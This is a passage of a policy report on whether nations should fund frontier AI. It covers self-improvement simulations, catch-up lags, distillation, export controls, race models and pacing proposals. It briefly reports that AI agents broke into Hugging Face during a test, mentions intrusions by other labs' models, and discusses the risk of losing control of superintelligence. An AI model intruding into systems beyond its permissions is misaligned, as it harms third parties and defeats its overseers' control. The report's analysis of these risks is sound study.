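Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. One response, full-stack denial, tries to both slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware supply. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each response prevented the 100-fold gap by year 20.

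| Response at a fivefold gap | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial failed in about 88% of the cases with self-improvement, where it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years. Without self-improvement, it nearly always worked, and where it failed, it still delayed the gap by almost seven years. The results in the right-hand column come from only about 80 runs.

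The low success rate against self-improvement also depends on how Sytsma defined strong denial. It lowers λx by 0.06, but the simulations include values of λx as high as 0.50. In most of these runs, λx stays above zero after the follower acts, and the lead continues to reinforce itself. A more drastic intervention might work better if the follower could find one.

Acting sooner helped most where self-improvement was present. In those cases, strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early, but the success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Without self-improvement, a short delay made strong denial only slightly less effective, but it reduced the effectiveness of weaker versions more. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, which fits the self-improvement cases better than the others.

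Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. In the best-known example, American export controls on advanced chips, the country usually considered the leader is instead restricting its main rival. A country that depends on foreign chips and models might recognise the danger in time but be unable to respond.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The simulation shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the runs assumed self-improvement from the start. That choice largely explains why so few runs converged and why self-improvement appears in 96% of the extreme outcomes.

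About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-improvement, and 1,942 of them (roughly 78%) reached the 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so runs without it, 82 (about 5%) did. If the chance of self-improvement were one in ten and the rest of the model stayed the same, the overall chance of a 100-fold gap would be about 13% instead of 51%, and about half of all leads would fade.

Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months. He assumes that automated research would quadruple that pace, that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower. Together, these imply that the gap widens by about 0.5 a year. However, the model multiplies the existing gap by this figure, so the lead widens faster as it grows. A fixed fourfold speed-up would not have that effect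 by itself, so the top of the range is more extreme than the estimates behind it.

The equations allow a lead to grow forever. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did could level off at a very large but finite size. A ceiling on performance would also help the follower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) analyses what happens when leading models and cheaper ones improve towards the same upper bound. The leading models approach it sooner but then have little left to gain, so the cheaper ones catch up. This applies only to abilities that have such a bound. A test score cannot exceed 100%, but it is less clear that the value of scientific discoveries has a comparable limit.

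The assumed speed of copying may matter as much as self-improvement. At the fastest rate in Sytsma's range, the quality gap shrinks by about 26% a year if nothing else affects it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a possible pause in AI development, assumes that copying closes just over a tenth of the capability gap each month, or about 72% in a year. Copying slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped altogether.

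With Gan's rate in place of Sytsma's, λx would be about −1.28. The development flywheel would still produce a growing lead if hardware were plentiful (0.81 against about 0.26), but the lead would stay bounded when hardware became scarce (0.09 against 0.13). Neither rate is a measurement. Gan's applies to AI capability at the frontier, while Sytsma's applies to the technology of a whole economy, which probably takes longer to copy. Judging which leads would last therefore requires evidence of how fast rivals have caught up in practice.

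Sytsma also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour in every task. This assumption suits a world with artificial general intelligence, but it poorly describes AI that excels at some tasks and fails at others. In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and finds that a lead can still reinforce itself. The effect of deployment then depends on how much AI is already in use. While people still do much of the work, additional AI adds less to output, which weakens every feedback loop that runs through deployment. The model is therefore least reliable when AI progress is gradual.

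The model also leaves out accidents. It assumes that AI always does what its operators intend, so more deployment always means more income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a threshold of alignment, meaning how closely the goals of AI systems match what people want. Below that threshold, each additional AI agent diverts more resources than it contributes in output that people have checked. In such an economy, the country that deployed AI fastest would lose the most, and the follower could benefit from having waited. For a lead in deployment to raise income, a government would have to spend on making the systems reliable and on checking their work.

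Sytsma's two economies have no allies and do not trade, which can matter a lot. Forethought shows that if the United States produced a quarter of the world's output and growth fed on itself, the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another, because together they would have three-quarters. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else.

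Forethought thinks copying is an even stronger objection. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are, and many of the new machines designed by AI would then be built there. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would reduce the country's own income in the short run, and its companies would have a strong incentive to resist.

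### Wide use can also produce a lasting lead

An early lead in using AI can become permanent even while the underlying technology keeps leaking to the follower, as in Sytsma's flywheel and hardware moat. These cases are exceptions to the usual argument for investing in the frontier, which treats diffusion as the choice for a world where leads do not last. The simulations suggest that they are rare compared with self-improvement, but cannot show how rare they would be in reality.

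*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that an early lead in AI endures. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet Chinese models quickly closed much of the gap. This is good evidence that money and chips do not guarantee a lasting lead in capability, but weaker evidence about income. Two countries with equally good models could still diverge in income if one used its models far more widely and had the data centres to keep doing so. The think tank CFR similarly cautions that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most economically from AI by leading at the frontier.

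However, adoption alone would probably not be enough. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, the lead grows only if μ is above about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 3.6% of national income on AI infrastructure every year. By his figures, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of world output in late 2025. A government hoping to turn wide use into a lasting lead would also have to pay for chips, data centres and electricity, so the division between frontier and diffusion spending is less sharp than it looks.

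The country would also have to keep what it learned. In Sytsma's model, using AI within a country improves that country's own AI. When a hospital or factory runs a foreign company's model, the lessons from that use may go to the foreign developer instead. The hospital or factory still becomes more productive, which may be reason enough to pay for adoption, but the spending would not create the feedback needed for a lasting lead.

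## How quickly can rivals copy a breakthrough?

The value of a government's frontier spending depends heavily on catch-up time, the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader has already shown. If a rival matches a new model after four months, the leader has had a four-month advantage. That can still be worth the money, because the leader might use the time to fix weaknesses in its software before hostile hackers have equally good tools, or its progress might compound quickly enough for the lead to grow.

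### What a four-month lag is worth

The size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
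| 1 year | 26% | 59% |
| 2 years | 12% | 26% |

Time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, which means they double every 3.6 months. At that pace, if the leader's models could complete 16-hour tasks, the models of a follower four months behind could complete tasks of about seven and a half hours. If time horizons doubled every two years instead, the same four-month gap would put the leader 12% ahead, and many users would not notice the difference.

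Faster progress at the frontier also widens the gap if the follower copies only as quickly as before. If the leader goes from doubling every four months to every two, a follower four months behind trails by a factor of four instead of two. The follower would have to cut its lag to two months to keep the gap the same.

### Measured catch-up times

Most measurements compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between closed and open-weight models partly overlaps with the gap between the United States and China.

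Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

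That test is lenient, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score must exceed the closed model's. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The lag has therefore been fairly stable, but "four months" is at the low end of what the data support.

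The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skill in cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the best closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so the four-to-seven-month range understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

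AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later results suggest they have not done so quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index.

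Estimates of how far a model lags the frontier can depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results imply that V4-Pro was about two months behind, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. On a public mathematics test, V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 100%. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Over the whole set, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task, so if V4-Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

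Developers can tune a model to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* also finds that these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap for Chinese models, because testers often rent them from outside hosts that may run them badly. CAISI guarded against this by running V4-Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. An eight-month gap is therefore more credible for this model than a two-month gap.

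It is also close to the longer-term average. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a Stanford estimate that only 2.7% separates the two countries' best models. That figure is a difference in scores, and even a small one can represent many months of work.

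### What the benchmarks leave out

These measurements start from the day a model becomes public. If a laboratory had used the model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival measured as four months behind would actually be seven months behind. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. This unmeasured lag matters most if AI is speeding up AI research, since laboratories can use unreleased models to build the next ones.

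Running a benchmark also takes only enough chips for the test, whereas serving an economy takes enough for millions of users. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run far fewer copies of it for customers or research.

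Cheaper models partly offset a shortage of chips. At list prices, AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But Opus 4.5 was expensive. When CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Savings of that size would not make up for a tenfold shortage.

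A rival's model can trail the frontier and still be good enough for some purposes, including ones that harm people. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### How rivals copy

Rivals can often copy a breakthrough once they know it is possible and have a few public details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. However, the speed varies a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match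 GPT-4. They produced a capable reasoning model only four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, though it did not fully catch up.

Rivals that know the method behind a breakthrough still need compute to copy it. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that fully understood a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot just copy a finished method.

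Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions between the United States and China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. The American advantage in attracting researchers may be shrinking. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year.

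Followers also make discoveries. A shortage of chips pushes them to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But experiments need compute, and most of the best-known advances came from companies that had plenty of it. When followers publish their models, the leaders can learn from them too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

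Distillation means training a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. It saves a rival much of the work of discovering good answers, but smaller copies are less capable. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute a rival needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Rivals still have to run their own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

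Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be faster than any of these. The thief would need only enough chips to run the copy, not a training run, and so could match that model almost immediately. The developer could not recall the copy or monitor its use, and the thief could strip out its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But the thief would not get the staff, data and experiments behind the next model, and could fall behind again. The main defence is the developer's security, including strict limits on who can reach the weights and on how data leaves the machines that hold them. If a government funds frontier models but not this protection, its rivals may obtain the models too.

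### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also says that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. By its own figures, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, or 1% of the total. That many exchanges can be useful if the questions are well chosen, but it is hard to attribute most of DeepSeek's progress to them.

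On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI identified related activity by more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people with links to Moonshot. The Information later reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data to confirm it. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models this way. In July, researchers had criticised the lack of evidence for similar claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

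The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The review shows that distillation from American models is common in Chinese research and industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The published examples mostly concern specific skills in smaller models, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese developers built their best ones. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

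New defences may help to show whether distillation is the main reason the lag is short. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. If distillation is the main reason, the lag should lengthen once all the leading developers have similar protection. Protection at one company is not enough, because distillers can turn to another. IBTimes UK reports claims that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser.

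### What export controls have slowed

American limits on chip sales have not stopped Chinese developers from following closely. CAISI found that the Chinese model V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight months later. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, eight months of ordinary progress would halve the compute needed. Copying, distillation, better data or errors in the estimates would have to explain the rest.

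A steady lag could mean either that the chip controls made little difference or that they stopped China from catching up, because nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got with unrestricted access to chips. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls look weaker than they are, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Epoch AI regards compute as the largest influence on who can compete at the frontier, and guesses that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the overall compute gap has too.

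The chip controls probably limit how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best model can be. A country can gather scarce chips for one large training run, but it needs many more to run the resulting model across its economy. Chinese policy is consistent with such a shortage. A national manufacturing plan from January 2026 supports distillation for industrial use, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that need less computing power.

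Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. Even before that, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while China was behind in making its own chips. Smuggling, renting chips through foreign cloud services and better Chinese chips could weaken the controls over time. But automated research could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

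## If AI begins to improve itself, should a nation concentrate its money at the frontier?

The case for concentrating public money at the frontier holds only if four premises are true: automated research will speed up AI progress, the leader will then pull further ahead of its rivals, a wide lead will turn into economic or military power, and public money will put the nation in the lead.

Two American documents made this case prominent in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and predicted that the US government would take charge of the effort by 2027 or 2028. In November,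 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its leading recommendation a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has gained the most support since 2024, above all from METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, although nobody has shown that the acceleration can sustain itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates what full automation might add. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would supply the labour of a million people. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year.

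The second premise, that the gap will keep growing, is less secure. It requires the leader to improve faster than others can copy its advances. That happens in most of the RAND simulations, but Chinese models have so far stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. A rival that stole a model's weights could close the gap even faster.

On the third premise, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military power. The lesser would let a state subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The greater, which they call a strategic monopoly, would let a state use AI to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher.

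Eric Drexler, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, doubts that any state can count on such results. Systems that excel in controlled settings often fail once an opponent tries to defeat them, and tanks, radar and small drones all had unexpected effects in war. Governments also don't know what their rivals have. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. These are good reasons to distrust anyone who is confident of winning, but they do less to reassure a government that fears losing, since it can't be confident that its rival's AI will fail.

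The fourth premise looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because private money has become plentiful. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy of about $30 trillion would be around $120 billion. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A government might therefore speed up progress more by granting permits and protecting laboratories against foreign spies than by adding cash.

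The argument also depends on the nation controlling what it builds, since arriving first is no advantage if control fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. KTVU lists other intrusions by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. None was catastrophic, and several happened because someone had set up a test badly. But the models were much weaker than superintelligence, and the companies that built them were trying to contain them.

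### One project or several laboratories

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI have different arrangements in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Commission's idea as a desert compound full of top researchers, with chips the government has redirected under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first. The Commission actually recommended a looser arrangement, in which the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and give their orders the highest defence priority. Aschenbrenner also expected something short of nationalisation, a joint venture in which the laboratories would work with the government much as defence contractors do.

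The best technical reason for a single project is that it could pool chips. If three equally equipped laboratories combined theirs for one training run, the run would have three times the compute that any one of them could supply. By the estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that would add about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. This would nearly double a seven-month lead over China, but it would be a one-time gain.

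Funding separate laboratories raises the chance of a breakthrough when nobody knows which direction will lead to it. If three laboratories work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding it in a given year, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. A single project can also fund several teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several methods of enriching uranium and two bomb designs, but teams that answer to the same leaders tend to share the same mistaken assumptions. The case for one project is therefore strongest when researchers already know the next step and mainly need the money and chips to take it, and weaker when AI research depends on new ideas.

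Secrecy could slow copying, as the second premise requires, but it raises a similar difficulty. The Manhattan Project was extremely secretive, yet Soviet spies still obtained its bomb design, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. A secret AI project would also lose top researchers it needs, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a large fraction of them are Chinese nationals. And it would lose outside scrutiny. METR could correct Anthropic's public account of its own acceleration only because the company had given it access.

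A government could use emergency powers under either arrangement. The Commission's top priority rating would oblige suppliers to fill the programme's orders before anyone else's. Under the Federal Power Act, the US energy secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, though an order that conflicts with environmental law expires after at most 90 days unless renewed. These powers work quickly, but they mostly redirect existing resources. Chips sent to the frontier programme are unavailable to hospitals and universities, and if an electrical transformer is missing, an order cannot produce one immediately.

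On balance, supporting several laboratories that meet strict security standards looks better than supporting a single project. It offers much of a single project's protection against theft without committing the country to one research programme. The main drawback is that the laboratories keep racing each other as well as China.

### How competition lowers caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that drawback in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of μ (mu), then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

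A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

What the teams choose depends on what they know. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and there are n teams, each settles on

safety = μ / (n × e)

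If everybody's capability is public, only the gap between the two best teams matters:

safety of the leader = gap / e

In both cases safety cannot exceed 1. If the leader were more careful than the second formula specifies, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own safety, overtake and win. The leader therefore limits its safety to the level the formula gives.

The table uses the formulas to calculate the average chance of disaster in invented cases where enmity is at its maximum of 1.

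| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. It is less likely when skill matters more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Surprisingly, teams take more risk on average when they know one another's capabilities, because the leader often discovers that a rival is close behind.

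Merging a country's laboratories would reduce the number of competing teams at home, which is an argument for a single project. But the international race would continue, and a rival that saw the merger as a bid for dominance might become more hostile. The model is also very simple, with one race, one winner, and teams that can neither make agreements nor observe how careful the others are. It shows how competition can lead sensible people to take enormous risks, but its percentages are not forecasts.

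### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a national project, but because they think rivals would not let it finish. If one state raced towards superintelligence, others would expect it either to lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or to keep control and dominate them. Both outcomes threaten their survival, so they would disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

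A rival could interfere in several ways. It could begin by spying, then recruit insiders to tamper with training data or hack the training process so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, strike with missiles. Burying the data centre would be a poor defence. By the paper's estimates, construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

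The proposal is to leave AI data centres vulnerable deliberately, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. Countries would put the data centres far from cities, give rivals some view of what goes on inside, and announce in advance which steps would provoke which response. A national budget based on this proposal would pay for intelligence, domestic chip factories and the use of AI in the economy and armed forces, but not for a rapid bid for superintelligence.

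The analogy with nuclear weapons fails on timing. Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, so a government can wait until it is attacked. Under MAIM, it would have to strike before the rival's project succeeded, so it would need to know when success was near. Even METR, with 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data, was unsure what might hold progress back, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The government might therefore wait too long, or attack a project that posed no danger.

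Sabotage might also delay AI development for less time than the theory requires. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or what the researchers have learned. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in April 2025 that the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

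Developments in 2026 are also difficult for the theory to explain. AI sped up AI research at American laboratories, but the two governments spent the autumn arranging an incident hotline and arguing over chips. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that no laboratory has yet reached "intelligence recursion", a term they reserve for fully autonomous research. Yet if automation increases a few percentage points at a time, there may be no obvious moment for a rival to act.

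Despite these problems with the warning, a government planning a crash programme should expect sabotage attempts, even if no stable system of deterrence emerges. Drexler thinks the danger would peak when the likely winner became clear, because the side that expected to lose might consider extreme measures. One of his examples is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which could destroy unprotected electronics over hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

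### Would both sides gain from holding back?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. If so, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, because the losing side has a strong reason to stop the winner. It also increases the risk of losing control of the AI and threatens liberal democracy.

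They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma people often assume. The table shows the difference using invented payoffs for the United States, where higher is better.

| US choice | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, so only penalties or rewards would change the best choice, not confidence that China will hold back. In the trust dilemma, the United States does better by racing only if China races. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that China will do the same. Anything that raises confidence in the other side's restraint, such as a way to check how it uses its chips, can therefore change the best choice.

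Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, and racing alone is worth 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, more than mutual restraint. With a 40% chance, it is worth only 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The change occurs at 20% in this example. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-throttle recursion. For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

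The main reply is that a rival may arrive first. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as one reason to reject a pause and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A rival arriving first corresponds to the 0 in the table, the worst outcome in both games. On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, China has the same reason to fear its own project, so it too should prefer mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

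But the leaders have to believe in the danger. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that US President Donald Trump, in a November speech, called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling. A president who thinks the risk is small will see a prisoner's dilemma, and so will a Chinese leader who believes him.

### From a letter to a six-week delay

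In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a voluntary moratorium would not work because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that the others had stopped. The following year, AI companies began to argue for a slower pace, a more modest aim than stopping.

Amodei (2026) set out the best-known proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and linked the essay's central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI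 reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real models.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

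In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said had a "real competitive cost", and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks for its next flagship model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the start moved from November to January, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by then. Dozens of engineers have already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and over 100 more employees are following.

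The delay is short compared with a year or two, and smaller experiments continue during it. A company could postpone a large training run and still learn how to make the next one much more effective.

Amodei doubts that voluntary steps are enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would let developers pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor their models.

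OpenAI has started to publish its perplexity scores, and complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. *Racing to the Precipice* argues that information about capability can make a race more dangerous, because it may reveal that a rival is close. Publishing scores would be safer if companies also disclosed their precautions, so that none had to assume its rivals were neglecting safety.

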